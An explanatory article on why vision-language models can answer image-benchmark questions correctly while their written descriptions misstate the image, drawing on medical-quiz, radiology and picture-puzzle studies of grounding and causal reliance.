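# Why vision-language models can score well on image benchmarks while their written reasoning misdescribes the image

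## What it means for written reasoning to be grounded in an image

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. Researchers compare these models mainly by how many questions about images they answer correctly. Most current models also write out some reasoning before the answer, and part of that reasoning describes the image. A statement about the image is grounded when the image supports it. For example, "The X-ray shows a fracture of the left wrist" is grounded if the X-ray does show that fracture, whatever the model concludes from it. Since 2024, several research groups have checked such statements against the images and found models choosing the right answer while describing things that are absent or leaving out what matters.

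### From pixels to written steps

A language model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Text enters the model as tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own vector, and an image must also be converted into vectors. In the common design, an image encoder, which is a neural network trained on pictures, cuts the image into small squares called patches and turns each patch into a vector. An image of 336 by 336 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14, yields 24 × 24 = 576 vectors. The encoder also passes information between patches, so the vector for a blue patch partly reflects whether sea or sky surrounds it. A smaller network, the projector, then maps these vectors into the space where the language model represents words, and the model receives them in one sequence with the tokens of the question. Designs vary, and the developers of the largest commercial models seldom publish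 theirs.

From there the model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the image, the question and everything it has written so far. For an image I, a question Q and a response of n tokens:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | I, Q) = P(y₁ | I, Q) × P(y₂ | I, Q, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | I, Q, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Nothing in this procedure compares a finished sentence with the picture. The model may give the words "a red boat" a high probability because of the image vectors, or because people usually mention red boats when they write about harbours.

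The reasoning a model writes before its final answer is called a chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) described it as a series of intermediate steps, in ordinary language, that lead to the output. They worked only with text. They put eight worked examples in the prompt, which raised the score of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

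A year later, in *The Role of Chain-of-Thought in Complex Vision-Language Reasoning Task*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried the same idea on pictures with GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model at the time. They tested it on Winoground, which has 400 pairs of images. The two captions for each pair use the same words in a different order, and the model has to match each caption to its image. When the prompt told GPT-4V to describe the relevant image information before answering, the share of pairs it matched correctly in both directions (caption to image and image to caption) rose from 39.25% to 58.75%. A description adds no information that the image lacked, but Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to putting visual signals into words, which a language model handles more easily.

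In one example, GPT-4V wrote that the coffee beans in a photograph "are whole and have not been ground yet". The first half is a perception step, which purports to report what the image shows. The second half is closer to an inference step, which draws a conclusion from something already stated. The boundary is often this blurred, and a grader checking perception steps has to decide where to draw it.

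### How researchers score image benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers. Its usual result is final-answer accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly regardless of the reasoning. AIMS's *AI2D_TEST*, listed by a Stanford lab, has 3,088 multiple-choice questions about science diagrams and counts a response as correct if its letter matches the right option. AIMS's *MathVista MINI* has 1,000 math problems, including some with free responses, but it also scores only the match with the reference answer. Open answers need a looser comparison, so Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* specifies a language model as an "equality checker" for HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question test in which 272 questions come with an image. Scale Labs' *Introducing VISTA* objects that accuracy alone gives little insight into how a model reasoned about an image.

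By late 2026, models scored high on the established tests. AIMS marks AI2D_TEST as saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between the best models. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic disciplines, Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 89% and Gemini 4 Argon at 88%.

Scores are lower on the images scientists use in their work. Lau, Udumulla and colleagues built the VIALS benchmark from 161 tasks on gel blots, microscopy images, plasmid maps and similar laboratory material, rather than polished textbook figures. In their tests, frontier models that described everyday photographs fluently could not interpret these images accurately. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, later gave models tools for enlarging and measuring the images. It ran each task three times and gave credit only if all three answers were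 correct. In its 6 November results, published as *VIALS-AA* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64% (103 tasks), ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 63% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 61%.

Two newer models were released too late to be included in those results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, reports improved vision. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), dated 17 November, ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Claude Fable 5.2. That index consists mainly of text tasks, so the MMMU-Pro figure is the better guide to how the OpenAI model handles images.

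### Crossing the description with the answer

All of those percentages are based only on the model's answers. To assess the descriptions as well, a researcher must also judge whether the model's account of each image is valid, meaning that it meets some stated standard of correctness. Combining the judgements of answer and account gives four cells, shown below with invented numbers for a set of 100 questions.

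| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description valid | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Description invalid | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Suppose one of the questions shows three blue boats at a jetty and asks how many boats there are. If the model writes "three blue boats" and answers three, the case belongs with the 60. If it writes "three red boats" and answers three, the case belongs with the 20, because the colour is wrong but the answer is right. If it writes "four boats" and answers four, the case belongs with the 15, because both the description and the answer are wrong. In the remaining five cases, the model gives a valid description and then a wrong answer, as Wu and colleagues saw GPT-4V do on Winoground.

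Final-answer accuracy here is 80%. The valid-description rate is 65% over all items (65 of 100) but 75% among correctly answered items (60 of 80). The 20 correct answers with flawed descriptions are therefore 20% of all questions and 25% of correct answers, and either figure could appear in a headline.

If a paper reports only the total numbers of correct answers and valid descriptions, a reader cannot work out how often correct answers come with valid descriptions. For example, if a model gives 80 correct answers and 65 valid descriptions on 100 questions, it could get both right on anywhere from 45 (80 + 65 − 100) to 65 questions. The valid-description rate among correct answers could therefore be anywhere from 56.25% to 81.25%.

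The rate among correct answers is useful to someone who knows an answer is right and wants to know how much that supports the explanation. The rate over all items is more useful to a doctor with a new scan, who has no reference answer. Comparing models by the rate among correct answers requires care, because a stronger model answers more of the hard questions correctly, so its rate covers harder images than a weaker model's does.

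Which row of the table an item falls in depends on the standard of validity. A grader who requires every detail to be true will move items from the upper row to the lower one, even though the model hasn't changed.

### Whether the description is true, and whether the answer depended on it

A valid description fits the image, but the model may not have needed the description or the image to reach its answer. Causal reliance is the dependence of the answer on the image or on the written reasoning. Researchers test it by changing one or the other and checking whether the answer changes.

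If one of the three boats in the earlier example has its sail up, the right answer to "How many boats have their sails down?" is two. In the simplest case, the model writes "three boats, one with its sail up" and answers two. When an experimenter changes "three" to "five" in the written text and lets the model continue from there, the answer becomes four. This change shows that the answer depended on the description, which was true before the edit.

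A model can also base its answer on a false description. Asked how many boats have their sails down, the model writes "four boats, two with their sails up" and answers two. Both numbers in the description are wrong, but the errors cancel and the answer is correct. If the experimenter changes "four" to "five", the model answers three, so it was using its own faulty text.

Now the model writes "four boats, one with its sail up", which implies the answer three, but it still answers two. Correcting "four" to "three" doesn't change the answer, but covering the picture does. The answer therefore depended on the image but not on the false description. The models' design allows this. In Wu and colleagues' notation, a model that answers directly computes P(Answer | Image, Question). Writing a description first adds it to the conditions without removing the image, so the image can influence the answer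 either directly or through the description.

The remaining combination, a true description that the answer doesn't depend on, is the easiest to miss, because a grader who checks only for truth would give the response full marks. Suppose a model is shown the same photograph and asked, "Which part of a boat catches the wind: the anchor, the rudder, the sail or the keel?" It writes "the picture shows three boats, one with its sail up" and answers "the sail". The description is accurate, but the question can be answered without the photograph, so the answer would stay the same if the description changed in any way or the photograph were removed.

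A model writes from left to right, so its answer cannot rely on reasoning that comes after it. Wei and colleagues used this as a control. LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, solved 6.5% of the GSM8K problems when it gave only an answer, 14.3% when it reasoned first, and 6.1% when it reasoned after answering. So the gain came from having the steps available when the model produced the answer. These scores are averages over a whole benchmark, however, and in any single response, reasoning that precedes the answer may still have played no part in it.

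### How a description goes wrong

Descriptions can fail in a few ways. The model may invent an object, such as a lighthouse behind the three boats. It may name a real object but get its attributes or count wrong, such as saying red instead of blue or four instead of three. It may identify the objects correctly but get the relation between them wrong, such as placing the boat to the left of the jetty when it is on the right. Or it may leave out the detail needed to answer the question, even though everything it does say is true.

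Some of these are harder for models than others. Wu and colleagues sorted GPT-4V's Winoground results by the kind of distinction each pair required. When the model gave its description in one turn and its answer in the next, it got 40 of 47 colour items right and 23 of 27 items that depended on a number. It got 13 of 24 right on size or amount, and 9 of 16 on spatial relations from an object's own point of view. These figures measure answers rather than descriptions, and the groups are small, so they only hint at where the descriptions were weak.

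The VIALS-AA results include a case where a current model got a relation wrong. One task shows a gel, in which proteins are separated by size, and asks for the molecular-weight range of spot number 22. The printed label "22" is slightly above the faint spot it marks. Grok 4.7 spent 27 turns on the image, using grids, thresholds and reference lines, then answered 50–70 kilodaltons, citing the label and the line leading from it. The reference answer is 40–50. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the label at about 53 and the spot at about 48.7 on the same image. Artificial Analysis infers that Grok read the position of the annotation instead of the protein. Everything Grok cited was in the image, so a check for invented objects would have missed the error.

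Omission is the hardest of these failures to grade, because every description of an image leaves out almost everything. Researchers can count omissions only if they first specify what a description must mention, such as the one finding that decides a diagnosis.

### Right answers without a valid description

A model that misdescribes an image can still reach the right answer in several ways, and the finished response often looks the same in each case.

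The wording of the question or its options may reveal the answer, as with the sail. MMMU-Pro was created partly for this reason. Codesota's *MMMU-Pro* describes it as a harder variant of an earlier test, MMMU, with ten answer choices and vision-only questions to prevent text-only shortcuts. Even without clues in the wording, a model can answer some questions from prior knowledge. For example, it hardly needs a photograph to give the colour of a stop sign. Researchers have measured the combined effect of wording and prior knowledge by removing the images from benchmarks and counting the questions that models still answer correctly.

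The test item may also have been in the model's training data, which Scale Labs identifies as a threat to the integrity of image benchmarks. A model that has memorised the answer can give it without using the image, and can still write a fluent description of the image before answering.

The format of a test affects how much a model can score by luck. A model that guesses blindly on 40 questions can expect to get ten right if each question has four options, and four right if each has ten. MMMU-Pro is used in both formats, and Vals AI ran a four-option version with about 1,700 questions. VIALS-AA reduces the role of luck much further by requiring a model to succeed in all three runs of a task. Three independent one-in-four guesses would all be correct only once in 64 attempts. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved around three-quarters of the VIALS-AA tasks at least once, about as many as GPT-6 Astra, but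 solved only 45% of them in all three runs.

The concern about luck is older than vision-language models. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought in which LaMDA had reached the correct answer to a GSM8K problem, and found almost no faulty logic or arithmetic. Their paper reports two answers that were right by coincidence in the main text, but only one in the appendix. In the appendix's example, a third of 36 penguins go swimming and another third go into a cave. LaMDA calculated that each third was 12 penguins and gave 12 as the number left behind, without subtracting. The answer is correct only because the remaining penguins are also a third of the group.

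Wei and colleagues warned that a model is much more likely to reach the right answer through incorrect reasoning on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions than on GSM8K, where it must produce a number that is hard to hit by accident. For example, on AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five options, LaMDA scored 20.6% with chain of thought, almost exactly what guessing would give. Many image benchmarks use multiple choice, so the reassuring result on GSM8K does not carry over to them. In 2024, physicians who graded GPT-4V's rationales on a medical image quiz found correct diagnoses that rested on faulty descriptions of the image.

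Finally, a model may use visual information that it never writes down. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4V describe each Winoground image, then gave only the description to GPT-4. GPT-4 chose the right captions for 72.25% of the pairs when it answered at once and 78.75% when it first analysed the options. When GPT-4V did the second step instead, it scored 79.50% and 80.00%. Wu and colleagues took the gap as a sign that descriptions leave out relevant details, although GPT-4 and GPT-4V may also differ in other respects. More recently, in the gel task, GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once, looked at it and gave the correct range without recording any measurement that could be checked. So when a model answers correctly, a missing or faulty description is weak evidence that it ignored the picture.

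## GPT-4V's right diagnoses and wrong image descriptions in a medical quiz

The quiz was the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, in which readers see a photograph or scan, usually with a short case history, and pick one of five answers. Jin, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4V 207 of these questions and had physicians grade its explanations as well as its answers (*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, 2024). Earlier tests of the model on medical questions had mostly measured how often it answered correctly.

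### How the physicians graded the explanations

The questions had appeared between January 2020 and February 2024. Jin and colleagues entered each one in a separate chat, with web browsing off. Their prompt asked GPT-4V for three labelled parts. It had to describe the image under "Image comprehension", give relevant facts that the question did not mention under "Recall of medical knowledge", and finally use both to reach an answer under "Step-by-step reasoning". This layout keeps most perception steps in one place, so a grader can fault the description and still pass the reasoning.

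A senior medical student sorted the questions into nine specialties, and one physician took each. The physicians first answered the questions themselves, once from memory and once with references. They then compared GPT-4V's responses with the journal's answers and explanations, and graded each part of every response as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

An image description was correct if it accurately identified every key visual element relevant to the question, including any abnormalities. It was partially correct if it identified most of them but missed minor details or contained small inaccuracies that did not much change the interpretation. It was incorrect if it missed key elements, misread the image or included things that were not there. Jin and colleagues treat both lower grades as flaws, so only correct descriptions count as valid in their study.

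### 169 right answers, 60 of them with a flaw

GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly. The physicians scored 77.8% from memory and 95.2% with references. The difference between GPT-4V's score and the physicians' score from memory was not statistically significant. GPT-4V correctly answered 36 of the 46 questions that the physicians missed when working from memory.

The explanations were less impressive. Jin and colleagues report flaws as percentages of the correctly answered questions. Since 81.6% of 207 is 169, the percentages convert to these approximate counts:

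| Part of the explanation | Flawed, out of 169 right answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Image comprehension | 46 | 27.2% |
| Recall of medical knowledge | 15 | 8.9% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 21 | 12.4% |
| At least one part | 60 | 35.5% |

About 123 of the 169 correct answers, or 73%, came with a valid image description. For all 207 questions, Jin and colleagues say only that more than a quarter of the descriptions had flaws, so fewer than 75% were valid. GPT-4V gave the right answer with no flaw in any part of its response on about 109 questions, or 53%, compared with a final-answer accuracy of 82%.

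The three parts add up to 82 flaws in 60 answers, but a single mistake could count as several flaws. In one case, a man had seizures after starting the drug cyclosporine, and GPT-4V correctly diagnosed posterior reversible encephalopathy syndrome, a usually temporary swelling of the brain. His scans had bright areas in the frontal lobes as well as further back, but GPT-4V never mentioned the frontal ones. The physician graded the image description partially correct because of this omission and mentioned the frontal lobes again when marking down the reasoning.

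### Which flaws could have changed the diagnosis

The January 2024 preprint of the study, *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of GPT-4 Vision in Medicine*, comes with GPT-4V's full responses to the first 100 questions and the physicians' comments. Some of the flaws in these responses mattered far more than others.

One question concerned a man with tuberculosis who kept vomiting after meals. GPT-4V described three CT images when there were only two, and the physician graded the description partially correct. GPT-4V still gave the right diagnosis, superior mesenteric artery syndrome, and its argument did not depend on the invented image. It wrote that the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine, was squeezed between two arteries, which is the defining finding of the syndrome and matches the journal's explanation.

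Another patient, a man with HIV, had dark, layered plaques on his skin. GPT-4V described one plaque well but wrote that a second mark "may or may not be related" to his symptoms. The physician thought both were probably the same disease and graded the description incorrect. Recognising the second plaque would have strengthened the case for malignant syphilis, the right answer. But the case history already included a positive syphilis blood test, which GPT-4V cited, and only one of the five options was a form of syphilis, so this mistake was very unlikely to lead it to a wrong answer.

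The third example is more serious. The images were photographs of a man's eyes and an MRI scan of his head. According to the question, his pupils barely constricted in response to light but did constrict when he looked at something near, and the reader had to name this finding. The wording nearly states the answer, which is light-near dissociation. GPT-4V wrote that the photographs depicted blurry vision, which a picture of an eye cannot show, and difficulty looking upwards, although the man was not trying to look up in any of them. It was vague about the pupils. For the MRI scan, it mentioned an arrow pointing to some kind of lesion but did not say where the lesion was.

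The lesion's location matters because another option, Argyll Robertson pupil, is a similar reaction caused by syphilis of the nervous system. This patient's midbrain lesion explains the reaction without syphilis. GPT-4V never gave a sound reason for excluding Argyll Robertson pupil. If the question had given fewer clues, GPT-4V's description could easily have led to the wrong choice.

In all three cases, the written history supplied much of the diagnosis. Jin and colleagues did not rerun the quiz without the images, as other researchers have done with medical benchmarks, or alter a description to see whether the diagnosis changed. Their grades therefore measure whether the descriptions were true, but not whether the model relied on them to reach its diagnoses. The model may also have memorised some answers, since the quiz is online. Its main training had ended in 2022, however, and on the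 first 100 questions Jin and colleagues found no significant difference in its performance between questions from 2023 and older ones. That makes memorisation a less likely explanation for the high score.

### How firm the 27% is

Some of the 46 flawed descriptions had only minor faults, but the grades are too uneven to justify setting aside the "partially correct" ones and counting only those graded incorrect. The syphilis description got the lowest grade for being unsure about a second mark, while a description of a chest X-ray got "partially correct" even though GPT-4V had missed a large collection of fluid on the left side. GPT-4V then argued that heart failure would usually affect both lungs, ruled it out and gave the wrong answer.

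Other physicians graded more leniently. GPT-4V described a microscope image of a urine sample as showing an elongated, worm-like parasite, but the journal's explanation refers to oval eggs with a spine at one end. The physician graded the description correct and mentioned the spine only as "another subtle clue".

In the main analysis, one physician graded each question. To check how much the choice of grader mattered, Jin and colleagues recruited additional physicians for the 34 internal medicine cases and calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. Let pₒ be the share of cases on which two graders agree, and pₑ the share on which they would agree if each handed out the same mix of grades at random. Then:

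κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The physicians reached 0.698 on the reasoning and 0.562 on the medical knowledge, but only 0.470 on the image descriptions.

An invented example with two grades, valid and flawed, shows roughly how loose that is. Suppose two physicians each fault 25 of 100 descriptions and agree on 80 of the 100. Chance agreement would be 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.625) / 0.375, or about 0.47. Both physicians must then fault the same 15 descriptions, and each must fault 10 that the other accepts. The share of flawed descriptions is 25% according to either physician alone, 15% if both have to object and 35% if one objection is enough. Jin and colleagues' 27.2% could move by a similar amount under a different rule.

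The reported percentage of hidden flaws may be too low, because physicians who knew less may have overlooked errors. Jin and colleagues found that physicians who scored higher on the quiz themselves also tended to find a higher percentage of hidden flaws (a rank correlation of 0.917, where 1 means an identical order). But there were only nine physicians, and each graded a different specialty, so differences between the specialties may explain part of the pattern.

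The mix of questions also affects the rate. In the preprint, GPT-4V answered 88 of 100 questions correctly, and about 19 of those answers (21.6%) had a flawed image description. If those grades carried over unchanged to the final study, GPT-4V answered 81 of the 107 added questions correctly, with flawed descriptions in 27 of those answers (33%). The number of dermatology cases stayed at 34, so the added questions all seem to come from other specialties. GPT-4V may describe skin photographs better than scans and microscope slides, or the later grading may have been stricter.

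Jin and colleagues did not grade the physicians' own explanations, so we can't tell from their results whether a human expert would have done better. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) partly made this comparison in *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions*. They took 150 questions from a bank used by medical students and asked a doctor, a nurse and a medical student to compare GPT-4V's explanations with those of the bank's experts. The raters did not know whether an expert or GPT-4V had written each explanation, or whether GPT-4V had answered correctly. For the 95 questions GPT-4V got right, the raters preferred the expert's explanation 19 times and GPT-4V's 15 times, and had no preference 61 times. For the 55 it got wrong, they preferred the expert's explanation 47 times and never preferred GPT-4V's.

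That result is compatible with the seemingly less favourable grades in Jin and colleagues' study, because a reader can like an explanation that contains a false detail. Yang and colleagues looked for specific errors only in the 55 wrong answers. They found misunderstandings of the image in 42 of them.

### Clinicians' grades for newer models

Much stronger models have long since replaced GPT-4V, and clinicians have graded their explanations, mostly in radiology. In *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* (2025), Hirano, Miki and colleagues used 92 questions from Japan's board examination for radiologists. Two radiologists rated the responses from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) without knowing which model had written them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from the same period as GPT-4V, received a median rating of 2 from both radiologists, while Google's Gemini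 2.5 Pro received medians of 4 and 5. The ratings covered the whole response, so a high one could reflect sound reasoning as much as an accurate description of the image.

The same research group separated the two in a later study. Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026), in *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, tested three models from November 2025, along with Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 94 questions from the 2025 examination. Two radiologists rated each model's description of the image findings separately from the response as a whole. A description counted as poor if its average rating was 2.5 or lower. Miki and colleagues do not report how many poor descriptions came with right answers, but their totals imply a minimum:

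| Model | Right answers, of 94 | Poor descriptions, of 94 | Right answers with a poor description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 13 | at least 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75 | 27 | at least 8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75 | 34 | at least 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 70 | 35 | about 11 or more |

GPT-5.1, for example, gave 19 wrong answers, so at least 15 of its 34 poor descriptions, and possibly all of them, came with right answers. That is at least a fifth of its 75 right answers. These figures are not directly comparable with the 27% for GPT-4V, because the questions differ and the standard here is more lenient. A description with an average rating of 3 passes, while Jin and colleagues counted anything short of correct as a flaw.

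GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had the same accuracy, but GPT-5.1 had seven more poor descriptions. Gemini 3 Pro had far fewer than either. The radiologists sorted all 109 poor descriptions by type. In 47, the model described a lesion that did not exist, in 37 it found the abnormality but described it badly, and in 22 it missed the key finding. In the remaining three, all from GPT-5.1, the model made no evident attempt to interpret the image.

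One question was about a pregnant woman with a cyst on her left ovary. A nodule in the cyst's wall made it look like cancer, and two of five newly qualified radiologists chose a wrong answer. All four models correctly identified a benign endometriotic cyst. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 never mentioned the nodule, and GPT-5.1 also put the cyst on the wrong side. Only Gemini 3 Pro examined the nodule in detail and explained why it was probably not malignant. Scoring only the diagnoses would give all four models equal credit, even though two did not address the feature that made the question hard.

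As in the study of GPT-4V, the graders agreed less about the images than about the rest. Miki and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when two ratings are close, and obtained 0.65 for the image findings and 0.77 for the overall ratings. They also warn that radiologists may give a high rating to a model that infers a likely finding from the question and is right by chance.

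How convincing a description sounds is an even poorer guide to its accuracy. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (Von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 180 clinical images, with no answer options. Radiologists judged whether the findings a model described would fit the diagnosis it gave and, separately, whether the model had invented findings or misidentified the type of scan or body part. With some clinical context, Gemini 2.0's findings fitted its diagnosis 95.6% of the time. Yet it invented or misidentified something in 51.7% of all its readings, the lowest rate of the seven. Its diagnoses were right only 29.2% of the time.

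Models' explanations were also poor for electrocardiograms, tracings of the heart's electrical activity. In *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, two clinicians found 12 of 37 explanations by Gemini 2.5 Pro fully correct and 20 completely incorrect. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, two of 40 were fully correct. These counts cover all the explanations the clinicians reviewed, whether or not the diagnosis was right.

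Accuracy also falls on harder cases. On the difficult scans in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), GPT-5 made the right diagnosis 30% of the time, compared with 83% for board-certified radiologists. In their reasoning, the tested models sometimes wrote summaries that did not match the findings they had just listed. A grader who checked only the findings would miss these errors.

*Medical Thinking with Multiple Images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from teaching cases with several images each. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 57.2%. Of 202 labelled reasoning steps, 44 contained errors, and about 34 of those involved misunderstanding an image. Accuracy rose when models received image findings written by experts, but it rose only slightly or fell when they had to work from findings they had written themselves.

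## Picture puzzles where the model must describe before it answers

In the medical quizzes, the case history often pointed to the diagnosis even without the scan. Picture puzzles like those in IQ tests depend much less on outside information, because the solver has to find the rule in the pictures. *VRIQ* (Visual Reasoning IQ; Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) contains 1,391 such puzzles, of which 788 are abstract, made of shapes and patterns, and 603 are "natural", showing everyday objects and scenes. The solver completes a sequence, fills the empty cell of a matrix, picks the odd one out, or recognises something after a rotation or from another viewpoint.

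People find these puzzles easy. On a sample of 300, volunteers with no time limit got about 90% of the abstract puzzles and 98% of the natural ones right. Models from 2026 do worse. When scores are weighted by the number of puzzles in each category, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its high effort setting scored about 70% on the abstract puzzles and 69% on the natural ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 47% on the abstract puzzles and 78% on the natural ones.

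In the first version of their paper, from February 2026, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues examined whether models failed puzzles because they misread the picture or misjudged the rule. For each failed puzzle, they asked the model short extra questions, such as how many red circles the picture showed. Across five older models, they attributed 56% of failures to perception alone, 43% to perception and reasoning together, and 1% to reasoning alone. But they asked these questions only about failed puzzles, so they could not detect right answers that followed a misread picture. The revised version, from October 2026, also covers right answers. It uses a subset of 209 puzzles called DiagVRIQ, with 98 matrices, 60 sequences and 51 odd-one-out puzzles.

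### Describing, solving and judging one puzzle

One DiagVRIQ matrix has two rows. In the top row, an arrow leads from an ice cube to a glass of water. In the bottom row, an arrow leads from a solid chocolate bar to a question mark. The options are chocolate chips, melted chocolate in a bowl, broken chocolate pieces, and chocolate milk in a glass. Ice melts into water, so the answer is the melted chocolate. The chocolate milk is a distractor for solvers who match the glass instead of the change.

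The model must first describe the whole image, including every panel and answer option, as if to a reader who cannot see it. The prompt prohibits inferring the rule or the answer at this stage. The model then reasons about the puzzle and answers with a letter. It does all of this in one response, with the image in view throughout.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues grade the description against a reference that describes the picture without solving the puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drafted a reference for each item, and a human annotator checked it against the image. Each reference had to cover all panels and options without stating the rule or favouring any option. For the chocolate puzzle, the reference lists the ice cube, the water, the chocolate bar and the four options, with no mention of one thing melting into another.

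GPT-5.2 also judges the descriptions. It receives the image, the reference and the tested model's description, and returns a short justification and a yes or no. A description is valid if it correctly identifies the things shown, the panel layout and the answer options. The judge may accept minor differences in wording and small omissions, but it must fail a description that misidentifies, invents or leaves out something substantial, or that gets the layout wrong. It must ignore whether the description contains enough information to solve the puzzle.

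That last instruction makes this standard different from the one in the GPT-4V medical quiz, where the physicians looked for the visual elements relevant to the question. If a model called the chocolate chips "coffee beans" but described everything else correctly, the judge could fail the description for misidentifying an option, even though the mistake is irrelevant to the rule. A model that mistook the chocolate bar for a wooden plank would get the same label for a much more damaging mistake.

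### Accuracy with valid and with failed descriptions

Every answer follows either a valid description or a failed one, so a model's accuracy splits into two parts:

P(right) = P(valid) × P(right | valid) + P(failed) × P(right | failed)

Here P(right | valid) is the share of puzzles with valid descriptions that the model answered correctly, and P(right | failed) is the same share for the remaining puzzles. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues publish every quantity except P(right | failed), which follows by subtraction. For example, Claude Opus 5 answered 190 of the 209 puzzles correctly. It gave valid descriptions for 179 puzzles and answered 163 of those correctly. The other 27 correct answers must therefore come from the 30 puzzles with failed descriptions. As proportions, 0.856 × 0.911 + 0.144 × 0.900 gives its overall accuracy of 0.909.

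The last column below shows the result of the same subtraction for all five models, using the published counts. LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B are small open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters each. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are the newest of the five, although both now have successors.

| Model | Right answers, of 209 | Valid descriptions, of 209 | Right when description valid | Right when description failed |
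|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 56 (26.8%) | 25 (12.0%) | 13 of 25 (52.0%) | 43 of 184 (23.4%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 108 (51.7%) | 130 (62.2%) | 90 of 130 (69.2%) | 18 of 79 (22.8%) |
| GPT-4o | 177 (84.7%) | 193 (92.3%) | 175 of 193 (90.7%) | 2 of 16 (12.5%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 190 (90.9%) | 179 (85.6%) | 163 of 179 (91.1%) | 27 of 30 (90.0%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 184 (88.0%) | 177 (84.7%) | 156 of 177 (88.1%) | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |

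After a failed description, LLaVA and Qwen did no better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. For Opus 5 and Sol, a failed description made almost no difference to accuracy.

More than three-quarters of LLaVA's right answers (43 of 56) came with a failed description, compared with about one in seven for Opus 5 (27 of 190) and Sol (28 of 184). But luck could account for all 43 of LLaVA's, because guessing on the 184 puzzles where its description failed would produce about 46 right answers. Opus 5's description failed on 30 puzzles, and it still answered 27 of them correctly, while guessing would produce only seven or eight.

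The type of puzzle doesn't explain the pattern. Qwen described only 18 of the 60 sequences validly, so the difficulty of that category might have lowered the accuracy of both its descriptions and its answers, but Qwen also answered more accurately after valid descriptions within each category. On matrices, it was right 51 times out of 69 after a valid description and 7 times out of 29 after a failed one. On sequences, it was right 13 times out of 18 and 10 times out of 42, respectively. Opus 5 correctly answered all 12 of the matrices it misdescribed and 13 of the 15 sequences it misdescribed.

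Even so, Qwen's gap does not prove that its bad descriptions caused its wrong answers. A cluttered picture could lead to both.

The 209 puzzles also seem easier than VRIQ as a whole. GPT-4o solved 88% of the DiagVRIQ matrices, but only 62% of VRIQ's natural matrices and 30% of its abstract ones. Writing a description first may have helped, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. So the near-equal figures for Opus 5 may not hold on abstract puzzles, where it gets fewer than half right.

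Kanade and Ganu (2026), in *Do You See Me*, found that an older model also gave right answers while misreading the picture. They took 150 IQ-style puzzles from two existing benchmarks and annotated Claude Sonnet 3.5's responses by hand. Of its correct responses, 29.0% contained a visual perception error, and only 54.8% were free of perception, reasoning and arithmetic errors. They looked for errors anywhere in the reasoning rather than in a separate description, so comparing their 29.0% with the one-in-seven figure for newer models doesn't measure progress.

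### How a right answer can follow a failed description

Some mistakes in a description are harmless, like GPT-4V's invented third CT image in the medical quiz or the "coffee beans" in the chocolate puzzle. If the newer models' failed descriptions mostly contain mistakes like these, while LLaVA's are mostly wrong throughout, that alone could produce much of the difference in the last column.

A model may also recognize what is in an image but describe it wrongly. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) gives an example of a model whose long description of a picture included a dining table and a potted plant that weren't there. When asked afterwards whether the picture contained either object, the same model answered "No". A long description leaves more room for adding objects that usually go together than a short question about one thing does. In DiagVRIQ, the model still has the image when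 it picks an answer, so a model that writes "wooden plank" can still use the visual information about a chocolate bar.

The model also does not need to write the description before it starts working on the puzzle. By the time it writes its first word, it has already processed the image, the question and the options, and that computation may favour one answer. The instruction not to infer the rule controls what the model writes, but it cannot prevent that earlier computation from favouring an answer.

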